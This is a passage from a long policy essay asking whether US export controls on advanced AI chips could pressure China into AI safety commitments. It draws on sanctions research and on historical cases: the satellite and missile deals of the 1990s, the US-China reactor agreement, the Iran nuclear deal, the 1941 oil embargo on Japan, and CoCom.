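In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, the political scientist David Baldwin objected that a government can't decide whether to use sanctions from either count, because it has to compare sanctions with the alternatives, including the costs of each. If the only options are to sink or to swim, he wrote, it's no help to hear that swimming is a "notoriously poor" way to get around. A successful policy may cost more than its result is worth, and one that seldom works may still be the best available, especially if it is cheap, because the government can spend the savings on something else.

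The relevant alternatives to the chip controls are selling chips freely or selling them on conditions. Suppose the chance of a serious safety agreement within five years is 10% with the controls and 5% without them. The controls would then double the chance of agreement, but a dataset would most likely record them as a failure. If the chance is instead 40% with the controls and 60% without them, a dataset might well record them as a success even though they made agreement less likely.

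Telling these situations apart requires knowing how often rival states make similar promises when neither is withholding anything. Hufbauer and colleagues collected only cases with sanctions or threats, so they have no such comparison group. They try to fill the gap by using their judgment to score the sanctions' contribution in each case.

### Threats that worked

A count of imposed sanctions also tends to miss the easiest victories. Suppose a government backs 100 demands with threats of sanctions. Forty targets give in immediately. The government sanctions the other 60, and 12 of those give in later. A list of the sanctions it imposed would show a 20% success rate, although the government got its way 52 times out of 100. Statisticians call this a selection effect because the listed cases differ systematically from the rest.

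The real record shows the same pattern. Many attempts at coercion end at the threat stage, and these win significantly larger concessions than those in which the sender imposes sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues include threats in their definition, but only 11 of their 204 observations are threats that the sender never carried out, and they say they may have missed others. The two cases with perfect scores in the row for military potential, South Korea and Taiwan, both involved American threats against a friendly government.

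So the success rate of economic pressure in general is probably higher than the datasets suggest. But this does little to help the case for the chip controls, because they did not begin with a threat that China could have averted by giving in. Most of the easy concessions happen before sanctions begin. The cases Pape counted as successful or undecidable took 14 months on average, and the chip controls have now lasted more than four years. The research on threats is more relevant to measures that Washington has not yet taken. For example, Washington could tell Beijing privately what would lead the United States to tighten the new remote-access rule, and what would lead it to hold off.

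T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi later tried to fill this gap with a dataset called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which records threats whether or not the sender carried them out. Even with better data, scholars still disagree about why some sanctions work. According to Bapat and colleagues, some think success depends mainly on how much the target loses, while others think it depends mainly on whether the losses fall on the right people within the target country. If the second group is right, the chip controls have a weakness, because they directly hurt technology companies and not the officials who would have to approve a safety commitment.

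A group of economists maintains the Global Sanctions Database, which is larger than Hufbauer's collection and covers more recent sanctions. It relies mainly on official statements and press reports to decide whether sanctions achieved their aims. Officials have an interest in calling their own sanctions successful, so the larger sample does not remove the problem of judging success.

### Why rivals concede less

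Hufbauer and colleagues found that, in most categories, the sender and target had been on better terms when sanctions succeeded than when they failed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has offered an explanation, which he calls the sanctions paradox. Governments are most willing to impose sanctions where they are likely to gain the least. A government that expects more conflict with a rival is keen to impose sanctions, and will accept some losses as long as the rival loses more. But the rival expects the same conflict, and any concession will weaken it in the next dispute and may encourage further demands. Governments on friendly terms are more reluctant to impose sanctions on each other, but more willing to give way when sanctioned.

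The earlier example, in which China would lose 100 units under a chip ban and 30 by making a commitment, can include this effect. Suppose China also expects a crisis over Taiwan within ten years, and expects to lose another 50 in that crisis if it has accepted limits on its AI. Its total loss from the commitment is then 80, so it should comply only if the probability that the ban stays anyway is below 0.2, instead of 0.7. In general, an expected future loss of *f* lowers the threshold to 1 − (*c* + *f*)/*p*, where *c* is again the immediate loss from the commitment and *p* the loss from the ban.

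The size of *f* depends heavily on the commitment. An incident hotline makes neither side weaker, so *f* is about zero. A limit on training that applied only to China would make *f* very large. If the United States accepted the same limit and China could verify it, *f* might be small, or even negative if China expected to lose an unlimited race.

Hufbauer's tables fit Drezner's argument fairly well. Of the 43 observations involving modest policy changes, eight were between a sender and a target that were already antagonistic, and only one of those succeeded. Of the other 35, 21 (60%) succeeded. For other major changes, none of the seven demands between antagonists succeeded, compared with 10 of the other 26.

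These numbers are small, and the Soviet Union was the target in four of the eight modest cases, including the one success, the release of British prisoners in 1933. Antagonists also tend to trade less with each other, which leaves the sender with less to withhold, but China bought American-designed chips in very large quantities before the controls. Which group China would belong to is also unclear. Hufbauer and colleagues described its relations with the United States as "neutral" when American sanctions began in 1989 and 1991, and they might well choose "antagonistic" now. For a modest demand, changing the label from "neutral" to "antagonistic" would lower the base rate from 60% to about 13%.

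### Where the chip controls belong

Hufbauer and colleagues might leave out the chip controls, because they generally exclude export controls meant only to keep weapons and their ingredients out of a rival's hands. They do include CoCom and ChinCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War, because those controls were also meant to weaken the two economies. The stated purpose of the chip rules, to slow China's military modernisation, resembles that of the controls they exclude, but Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible is more like CoCom's.

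Pape would exclude the controls for another reason. He calls denying a target particular goods to prevent military improvements a strategic embargo. He does not count this as a sanction because it is not coercive: it stays in place whatever the target does. His 6% success rate is therefore not evidence about the chip controls unless Washington attaches a demand to them.

If the controls do belong in the dataset, they fit most naturally in the row for weakening military potential, where success means a weaker rival. If a chip shortage left Chinese AI far behind, the controls could score 16 even if China had promised nothing, and a signed safety agreement would not raise the score. The row's 31% success rate is therefore not evidence about how often denial leads to agreement.

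Whether the sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War succeeded depends on which goal is judged. Pape cited them as a failure because Iraq had lost 48% of its GNP for more than five years without giving in. After the American invasion of 2003, it turned out that Iraq's banned weapons programmes had been dismantled under a combination of sanctions, inspections and occasional air strikes. Hufbauer and colleagues score the same sanctions 9 for weakening Iraq's military potential and 1 for changing its regime.

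The 31% figure is probably too high for China even as an estimate of how often denial weakens a rival. Four of the nine successes in the row come from wars that the sender's side won on the battlefield. The other five were efforts to keep South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Iraq and North Korea from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The North Korean success was temporary. Pape disputes the Taiwanese one because Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. A safety commitment that nobody inspects could be broken in the same way.

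The row also contains six observations in which the target was the Soviet Union or China, and none of them succeeded. CoCom scored highest, with a 6. Hufbauer and colleagues think its goal was partly achieved, but they attribute this mostly to communist mismanagement. They accept, however, that withholding critical components held back particular Soviet and Chinese weapons. Six observations of two countries, several overlapping in time, are a small sample, but they are more relevant to China than the Libyan case is.

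In *Back & Forth 3*, a CSIS debate (Kumleben, Luck and Palazzi), Nick Kumleben argues that sanctions fail without the support of partner countries, and that this is an especially serious problem when great powers compete. The United States is well placed to get that support, given where the chip suppliers are. But CoCom also got the highest possible score for international cooperation, so cooperation alone is evidently not enough.

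If the United States used the controls to demand a safety commitment, the case would move to a different row. The book reserves "modest" for demands that threaten neither the target's government nor its military capabilities, and it may treat a demand as major if the target sees it that way, whatever the sender thinks. A hotline or an exchange of testing methods would probably count as modest. A limit on training would almost certainly be major, because Beijing regards advanced AI as important to its economy and armed forces. Inspections of data centres could be either, depending on what the inspectors could see.

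The choice makes a large difference to the base rate:

| What the controls are taken to be | Closest group of observations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to weaken a rival | All attempts to weaken military potential | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| The same, against a great power | Those aimed at the Soviet Union or China | 0 of 6 |
| Pressure for a modest commitment | All modest changes of policy | 22 of 43 (51%) |
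| The same, between antagonists | Those with antagonistic relations beforehand | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Pressure for a major commitment | All other major changes of policy | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| The same, between antagonists | Those with antagonistic relations beforehand | 0 of 7 |
| Sanctions without help from force | Pape's recount, all goals | 5 of 85 (6%) |

An advocate could defend any figure from zero to 51% by choosing a different row. Groups of cases that more closely resemble the United States and China tend to have lower rates, but they also contain fewer cases. A reasonable starting guess is perhaps one in ten for a major commitment and somewhat higher for a modest one. Even that guess assumes that Washington makes a clear demand.

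### What is missing from every row

None of the 204 observations is a close match. Great powers do appear as targets, including China five times, and no sanctions against China scored higher than 4. But no sender in these cases withheld a general-purpose technology, one useful across most of an economy, and demanded a promise about how the target would use it. CoCom restricted many technologies, some with civilian uses, but it aimed to weaken the Soviet bloc, not to obtain a particular promise in exchange for them.

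Such cases are rare partly because the opportunity seldom arises. A state can use a general-purpose technology as leverage only if it and its friends control the supply and the rival badly wants to buy it. Great powers have usually been able to make such technologies themselves, or have tried hard to avoid depending on a rival for them. The two economies are also much closer in size here than in the typical sanctions case. The sender's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's in 80% of the book's cases, and more than a hundred times in half of them, while the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Size may not matter much in itself, since senders with a smaller advantage also succeeded about a third of the time, often because they controlled some vital commodity or source of finance. Advanced chips could be such a commodity.

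The usual measure of pressure is also poorly suited to chip controls. Hufbauer and colleagues, like Pape, estimate what sanctions cost the target as a share of its GNP. A shortage of AI chips might reduce China's output very little in its first few years and still stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model as good as the best American one. If AI becomes as important as both governments expect, the annual loss of output would greatly understate how much China would concede to get the chips back. It would also understate what China would give up by accepting a limit on its AI.

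## Cases in which withheld technology was exchanged for promises

Governments have several times released something they were withholding in return for a security promise, and in two well-documented cases the promise came from China. In the 1990s China promised to limit its missile exports so that it could launch American satellites, and to end nuclear cooperation with Iran so that it could buy American reactors. In a third case, the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and let inspectors in. All three cases produced an agreement, so they can't show how often such offers succeed, but they do show what each side asked for and got, how long the agreements lasted, and what made them hold or fail.

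### Satellites for missile promises

China's state launch company, China Great Wall, began launching foreign customers' satellites in 1990. American firms such as Hughes built most of these satellites, so a launch usually needed an American export licence. Washington wanted China to stop selling missiles to Pakistan, above all the M-11, a short-range missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. It judged these sales by the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987 that restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and of the parts and technology for making them. China did not belong to the regime, but American law penalised foreign companies that made such exports.

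In June 1991 the administration of George H. W. Bush penalised two Chinese companies for sending M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. It blocked exports to China of fast computers, which are useful in missile flight tests, and of most satellites due to be launched there. Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November and announced, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines and that they covered the M-11. China's foreign ministry at first said only that it "may consider" observing them, and four days later that it "intends to abide". The administration asked for a written promise, received a secret letter in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions on 23 March. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 study for the US Congress, points out that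 China's public statements never named the M-11.

This first promise lasted less than a year. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2012) reports that a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre later testified that China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. Some American officials argued at the time that China might have kept its word if it had modified the missiles. The delivery may have been retaliation for Bush's decision that September to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, according to *China*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service chronology of the satellite controls.

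The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese organisations in August 1993. The State Department thought they covered all satellites, while the Commerce Department thought they covered none. Hughes and Martin Marietta, another satellite maker, lobbied hard against them, and within a week a senior official said that Washington was ready to discuss lifting them. In January 1994, nine months before China promised anything new, the administration gave up part of its leverage by exempting commercial communications satellites, which allowed three exports.

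The second promise, a joint statement of 4 October 1994, was more exact. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg at least 300 km. A missile's range falls as its warhead gets heavier, so a seller could previously claim that the M-11 fell just short of the limit by quoting its range with a heavier warhead. The new wording applied to any missile capable of reaching the limit, whatever warhead the seller intended it to carry. But it covered only complete missiles, and the sanctions of 1991 and 1993 had both concerned parts and technology. In 1995 the CIA reportedly found that China was still delivering missile parts to Pakistan. American intelligence agencies also reportedly agreed that China was helping Pakistan to build a missile factory.

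Washington was slow to act on evidence of violations. A formal finding that China had delivered complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan would have triggered much harsher sanctions. American intelligence agencies said publicly in September 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles, but the State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence". The administration took eight years to make the finding, Kan writes, and then waived the penalties in exchange for a third promise.

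That promise, made on 21 November 2000, was broader. China said it would not help any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and would publish a list of the missile-related goods it controlled. *State Department Statement on China's Missile Policy* (Boucher) noted that the list would include dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reported that, in exchange, Washington would resume processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets and would not punish China for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran.

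The third exchange broke down in less than ten months. On 1 September 2001 the State Department imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for sending missile technology to Pakistan, and the sanctions blocked satellite exports again. One dispute was about contracts that Chinese companies had signed before the promise. Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted Beijing to deal with those too, according to Arms Control Today (2001), and some of the other American conditions for lifting the sanctions were secret. China still published its export rules and control list in August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush.

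China gained very little from its third promise. Its rockets made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002, partly because the earlier trade had become a scandal in Washington. After failed Chinese launches destroyed American-built satellites in 1995 and 1996, engineers from Hughes and Loral, another American manufacturer, helped to investigate. Long March rockets are closely related to China's intercontinental missiles, so the business that the United States had offered in return for restraint in missile exports may have made China's own missiles more reliable. At least three classified American studies reportedly concluded that the engineers' help had harmed national security, and Congress tightened satellite licensing in 1999.

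The Chinese government did eventually stop transferring complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), although Chinese companies still supply parts and materials to programmes in Iran and elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much of this change is due to the satellites, because China was joining several arms-control treaties in the same years and wanted better relations with Washington for many reasons.

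### Reactors for an end to nuclear work in Iran

In 1985, the United States and China signed a civil nuclear trade agreement to let American companies sell reactors to China. Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and it suspended nuclear cooperation altogether after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The agreement was implemented almost 13 years after it was submitted to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

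By the mid-1990s the main obstacle to certification was Iran. China had planned to sell it power reactors and a plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. American officials told Beijing that they needed clear assurances on Iran before any certification. China also had other reasons to pull out. Israel, an important supplier to China's armed forces, objected to the sales, Iran had turned to Russia for a reactor, and Chinese officials said that Iran could not pay for the conversion plant. China suspended the reactor sale in 1995 and dropped the plant over the next two years, so it had already done part of what it later promised.

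In October 1997, on the eve of a summit in Washington, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen gave Secretary of State Madeleine Albright a secret letter promising that China would start no new nuclear projects in Iran after finishing two small ones, a research reactor and a factory for fuel-rod casings. As in 1992, a private letter let China make a precise promise without conceding in public, much as Schelling advised. China also issued rules on nuclear exports that September and joined a committee of nuclear suppliers in October. President Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and the congressional review ended on 18 March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

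The first test of the promise came the same month Clinton signed, when American officials learned that a Chinese state company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical that can be used to make the gas for enrichment, with false papers about the buyer. Washington protested, and Beijing stopped the sale. The promise had not prevented the negotiations, but it gave Washington a specific commitment to cite, and China still risked losing the unfinished nuclear agreement.

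Later evidence is more mixed. In early 2001 the CIA stopped saying in its reports that the promise appeared to be holding, and in 2003 its director said that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from it. China had also given Iran a blueprint for the conversion plant before it withdrew, and Iran later built the plant itself. Still, China gave up the large projects for good. It eventually got its reactors too. Westinghouse signed a contract for four of them in 2007, and the two governments renewed the agreement in 2015.

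The 1998 arrangement is also a useful precedent for chips. Clinton (1998) explained in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* that China gave the United States the right to know where American-supplied nuclear items were and how they were being used, and to confirm this through on-site visits. This right would last as long as the items stayed in China, but it did not cover China's dealings with Iran, which Washington had to follow through intelligence.

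### Relief for inspected limits in Iran

The most detailed of the three bargains, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 14 July 2015, covered Iran's nuclear programme. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. These countries mainly withheld access to oil buyers, banks and Iran's own money abroad, but also technology such as passenger aircraft. China had voted for four rounds of UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010.

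Iran promised to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer, and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It would also disable the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor the declared nuclear sites, the centrifuge workshops and the uranium mills. If they suspected an undeclared site, a dispute over access could last at most 24 days. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

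Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The UN sanctions ended, and the European Union bought Iranian oil again. The United States stopped penalising most foreign companies that traded with Iran and agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft.

The negotiators designed an unusual procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. Normally any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under the deal, any participant could complain of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief. A permanent member that had made the complaint could veto that resolution. China therefore agreed to a penalty it could not block, although the penalty would fall on Iran.

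Iran kept to the main limits for the next two years, except that it twice briefly held slightly too much heavy water, a material used in some reactors. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Two weeks later the administration published 12 demands, including an end to all enrichment. The other participants wanted to keep the deal, but their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft ordered by Iran's state airline, and Boeing none of the 80 ordered from it, when Washington revoked the licences for the sales.

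Iran waited a year, then gradually exceeded the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of this material. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, shortly before their power to do so was due to expire in October. The Council declined to extend the relief, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them. Snapback worked as designed, but seven years after the American withdrawal the limits on Iran had long since collapsed, and restoring sanctions could only punish it.

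### The bargains on four points

| | China's missile exports | China's nuclear work in Iran | Iran's own programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the demand narrow? | Vague in 1992, narrow in 1994, broad in 2000 | Yes, it concerned one country | Yes, with numerical limits |
| Could relief be withdrawn? | Yes, licence by licence | Yes, before delivery | Yes, and one country withdrew most of it alone |
| Could compliance be seen? | Mainly through intelligence, with long disputes | Mainly through intelligence | Yes, through inspections |
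| What did the promise limit? | Exports | Exports | The target's own capability |

A narrow demand makes a violation easier to prove but leaves a good deal uncovered. The 1994 wording settled the argument about the M-11's range, and China's help then took the form of parts and a factory. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If China promised that its developers would not publish the weights of certain dangerous models, a developer could keep the promise and still give a foreign client the training data and engineers to build a similar model. A limit on the compute for a single training run would encourage developers to stop just below it or to improve a finished model by other means. The demand would have to cover the obvious substitutes, and both sides would need a way to revise it as new ones appeared.

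The satellite launches also show why it is useful to deliver a reward in instalments. Washington could approve or refuse each launch, and a refusal cost China money within months. Chips would give Washington less leverage, because they keep working for years after sales stop. The United States could withhold the next shipment or refuse to service the last one, but it could not easily undo the training China had already done. A chip trade should therefore start with small deliveries. It would also need strict rules about technical help, given what happened when American engineers investigated Chinese rocket failures.

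When relief is easy to withdraw, it is also harder to assure the recipient that it will last. Snapback protected the other countries if Iran cheated, but if the United States left, Iran's only real protection was its ability to expand enrichment again. China would be in a stronger position under a chip deal, since it could keep the chips it had received and resume whatever training it had agreed to forgo. That might make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would also make Congress more reluctant. Since the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Chinese negotiators have good reason to doubt that one American president's promise will bind the next. The deal's failure is probably the most damaging evidence against the idea that good inspections and a precise text are enough to make an agreement last.

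Detecting a violation is only useful if a government is willing to act on it. American officials had satellite photographs of missile crates in Pakistan and still argued for years about what was inside. The uncertainty suited the administration, because a formal finding would have hurt American exporters and upset a relationship it was trying to repair. If Nvidia were selling China tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips under a safety agreement, an American administration would be similarly tempted to overlook violations. That would be harder if an independent body had to report them, as the IAEA must to its member states and the UN Security Council.

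On-site visits like those China accepted in 1998 could confirm that American chips were in the data centres where China said they were, but would not cover data centres full of Huawei chips. Inspectors could also count every chip and still not know what the chips were computing, whereas inspectors in Iran could measure how far the uranium had been enriched.

The fourth point is the most important difference from AI. In the first two bargains China gave up sales, and its own missiles and nuclear weapons were never under negotiation. The sales were not very large. Pakistan reportedly paid $83 million towards its M-11 contract in late 1992 and agreed to pay another $15 million in 1994. A 1989 agreement allowed China to launch nine American-built satellites by the end of 1994, which would have brought in $360–450 million at Western prices of $40–50 million each. In the earlier formula, the loss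 *c* was modest and the expected future loss *f* was close to zero, since selling Pakistan fewer missiles did not weaken China against the United States. Even so, China needed three rounds of pressure and kept its promises only in part.

The closest equivalents in AI are Chinese promises not to release dangerous model weights abroad, help foreign weapons programmes, or serve unscreened foreign customers. The two Chinese cases give some reason to think that Beijing would trade such promises for chips. It would probably want more in return than it did in the 1990s, because publishing weights matters more to Chinese AI developers than missile exports did to a large state industry.

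A promise to limit training would be more like Iran's, because Iran accepted limits on its own capability. It did so only after years of sanctions that nearly every large economy supported, including China. Iran was also a much weaker country, had already renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, and kept a smaller enrichment programme under limits that would expire. The six countries negotiating with Iran did not have to restrict their own nuclear programmes in return. China would hardly accept those terms from a single rival, so any limit on its training would almost certainly have to bind American developers as well, and none of these three cases shows how to negotiate a limit on both sides.

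## Cases in which denial came without an acceptable offer

In the 1990s China gave up some missile and reactor sales because the United States offered something China wanted on terms it could accept. In three other cases a government withheld a vital good or technology and either demanded more in return than the target would concede or offered no terms at all. Japan responded by going to war in 1941. The Soviet Union lived under a technology embargo for four decades but still signed arms treaties. China lost Soviet help with its nuclear programme, built the bomb itself and stayed out of the main nuclear treaties until 1992.

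### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

People who think the chip controls are dangerous often compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan. The hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio told an interviewer, "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023).

Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937 and needed oil for its forces. It imported about 90% of its oil, and the United States supplied 75–80% of those imports, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. From 1940 the United States stopped selling Japan aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper, but it kept selling ordinary oil. President Roosevelt thought that a complete cut-off would push Japan into attacking the Dutch East Indies.

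In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could attack Dutch and British colonies. Morton describes in *Japan's Decision for War* how Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials on 24 July if the territory became neutral. The offer led to no agreement. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps.

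Roosevelt meant to use the freeze to put pressure on Japan now and then, not to end oil sales. *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt* (Welles 1941), dated 31 July, proposed selling Japan ordinary grades of oil up to the normal amounts of 1935–36, and Roosevelt approved. But an exporter now needed both an export licence and a permit to take payment from the frozen funds. Under the procedure that the Treasury Department (1941) set out on 7 August, officials would refuse the permit to any exporter who did not already have the licence. Officials who favoured a full embargo, led by Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, used these steps to block every sale. Roosevelt found out later in August and let the embargo stand, for reasons that remain unclear.

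Historians disagree about how far the oil embargo was an accident. A Korean study (An 2024) summarises the two standard accounts. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that began soon after the First World War. If the standard accounts are right, Roosevelt had planned pressure that he could adjust, but he could not ease the resulting embargo without appearing to retreat. The Japanese government could see that no oil was arriving, but not whether Roosevelt had intended this.

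The United States would lift the embargo only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that the United States would next demand Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931. Record concludes that the United States was in effect demanding that Japan give up its empire.

At first the pressure strengthened the Japanese who wanted a deal. According to Morton, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, warned the emperor that the fleet had fuel for only a year and a half of war, and advised leaving the alliance and coming to terms. On 6 August the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt. Washington replied that the two governments had to settle their differences first, which convinced the army's leaders that talking was useless. By September Nagano was arguing that Japan should fight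 rather than submit.

In November, Japan proposed a smaller trade, offering to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. Secretary of State Cordell Hull drafted a three-month truce that would have allowed some sales for civilian use. He dropped it after China objected strongly, and on 26 November he repeated the demand for a full withdrawal from China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor eleven days later.

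Few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war, but they attacked because they thought their chances would only get worse. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the national planning board, told a conference on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Japan's navy then had about 70% of the American navy's tonnage. According to Record, the Japanese expected that figure to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, a podcast on Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, calls this fear of running out of time "temporal claustrophobia".

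### Future trade, or the war in China?

The political scientist Dale Copeland has built a general theory on this kind of reasoning. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that the trade they expect in future matters more than the trade they have now.

Suppose trade with a rival is worth 10 units a year to a state, and seizing what it needs by force would be worth 40 after subtracting losses from the war. If its leaders expect ten more years of trade, peace is worth 100 and they keep it. If they expect the rival to stop selling in two years, peace is worth only 20 and they have a reason to fight, even though this year's trade is the same. Under the theory, a state that can buy nothing today may still stay peaceful if it expects sales to resume. A chip ban that China expects to end could therefore be less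 dangerous than chip sales that it expects to stop.

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and found support for the theory in about 87% of them. Benjamin Fordham, in a set of reviews by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), criticises Copeland for studying only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, which left out rivals that traded and stayed at peace. Fordham also doubts Copeland's claim that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions for war. Assassinations had helped leave Japan with leaders who put great-power status above almost everything else, and other leaders might have chosen differently. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that Copeland does not explain how states come to expect more or less trade.

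Japan expected less trade largely because of its own conduct. On the rival view, the conquest of China had already made conflict with the United States likely, and the embargo mostly affected when it came. The order of events supports this view. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders decided to advance into Indochina and Thailand even at the risk of war with Britain and America. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's staff had been working on an attack on Pearl Harbor since January. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, though he also thinks the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it.

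The two explanations are compatible. Japan's expansion explains why the United States stopped selling oil, and the loss of oil explains why Japan attacked that December rather than a year or two later. The case is therefore good evidence that a sudden, total cut-off can bring on a war with a state already expanding by force, but much weaker evidence that withholding a technology would by itself lead a rival at peace to start a war.

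### CoCom and the arms treaties

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a closer match to the chip controls in its membership and methods. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on technologies that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. These included computers, software, telecommunications systems and machine tools.

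*Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of CoCom, distinguishes several policies that such a committee can pursue. In a strategic embargo, governments withhold only what would directly strengthen the rival's military. In economic warfare, they withhold much more, to weaken the economy that supports the military. In linkage, they offer or refuse trade to change the rival's behaviour. Only linkage includes a demand, so only it is coercion in Schelling's sense.

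American officials began with economic warfare, but their allies wanted to trade, and by the late 1950s CoCom had settled on a strategic embargo. In the 1970s Washington added linkage, tightening or relaxing its own rules in response to Soviet conduct. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) says the allies disliked this because they had joined to keep weapons technology from Moscow and did not want CoCom to become a political instrument. Washington could face a similar problem if it tried to use allied controls on chipmaking tools to bargain for AI safety, because the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to those controls on military grounds.

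It is hard to say how much CoCom held back Soviet computing. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that the controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s because of Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and the department's estimate supported its case for stricter enforcement.

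The embargo leaked. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, and American and West German companies helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. In the 1970s, when relations between the superpowers improved, CoCom members made thousands of exceptions a year.

The Soviet Union gained less from stolen technology than one might expect. The Soviet bloc based its main line of large computers on IBM's System/360, and the first of these machines appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had moved on to a newer line. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying kept the country behind, because the original had always advanced by the time the copy was ready. Soviet factory managers also had little reason to risk new methods, and technology spread poorly between military and civilian industry. Lind and Mastanduno consider this inefficiency perhaps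 the most important cause of the Soviet lag. On that view, the embargo lengthened a delay that would have existed anyway. The Soviet record is therefore weak evidence of how far similar controls would hold back a country that is better at using new technology.

Arms control continued alongside the embargo. In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim limit on offensive missiles. A second agreement followed in 1979, though the US Senate never ratified it. In December 1987, the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and let each side inspect the other's bases.

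The INF Treaty is a harder test than the first SALT agreements, which came when Washington was relaxing its export controls. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. In 1987, the year of the treaty, Washington was in uproar over the discovery that Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. An embargo on advanced technology evidently does not rule out a demanding agreement with inspections.

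It doesn't follow that the embargo helped. Some State Department officials wanted to ease the controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms. The Soviet Union also had about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so it could trade concessions on missiles without needing American computers as part of the deal.

### The trade agreement that Moscow refused

The best-known attempt at linkage in these years concerned emigration. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the normal American tariff rates. The Soviet government also wanted American credits. That same year, it imposed a very high exit tax on educated people who wanted to leave, most of them Jews. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia article, describes how Senator Henry Jackson responded with an amendment that made the trade benefits depend on freer emigration.

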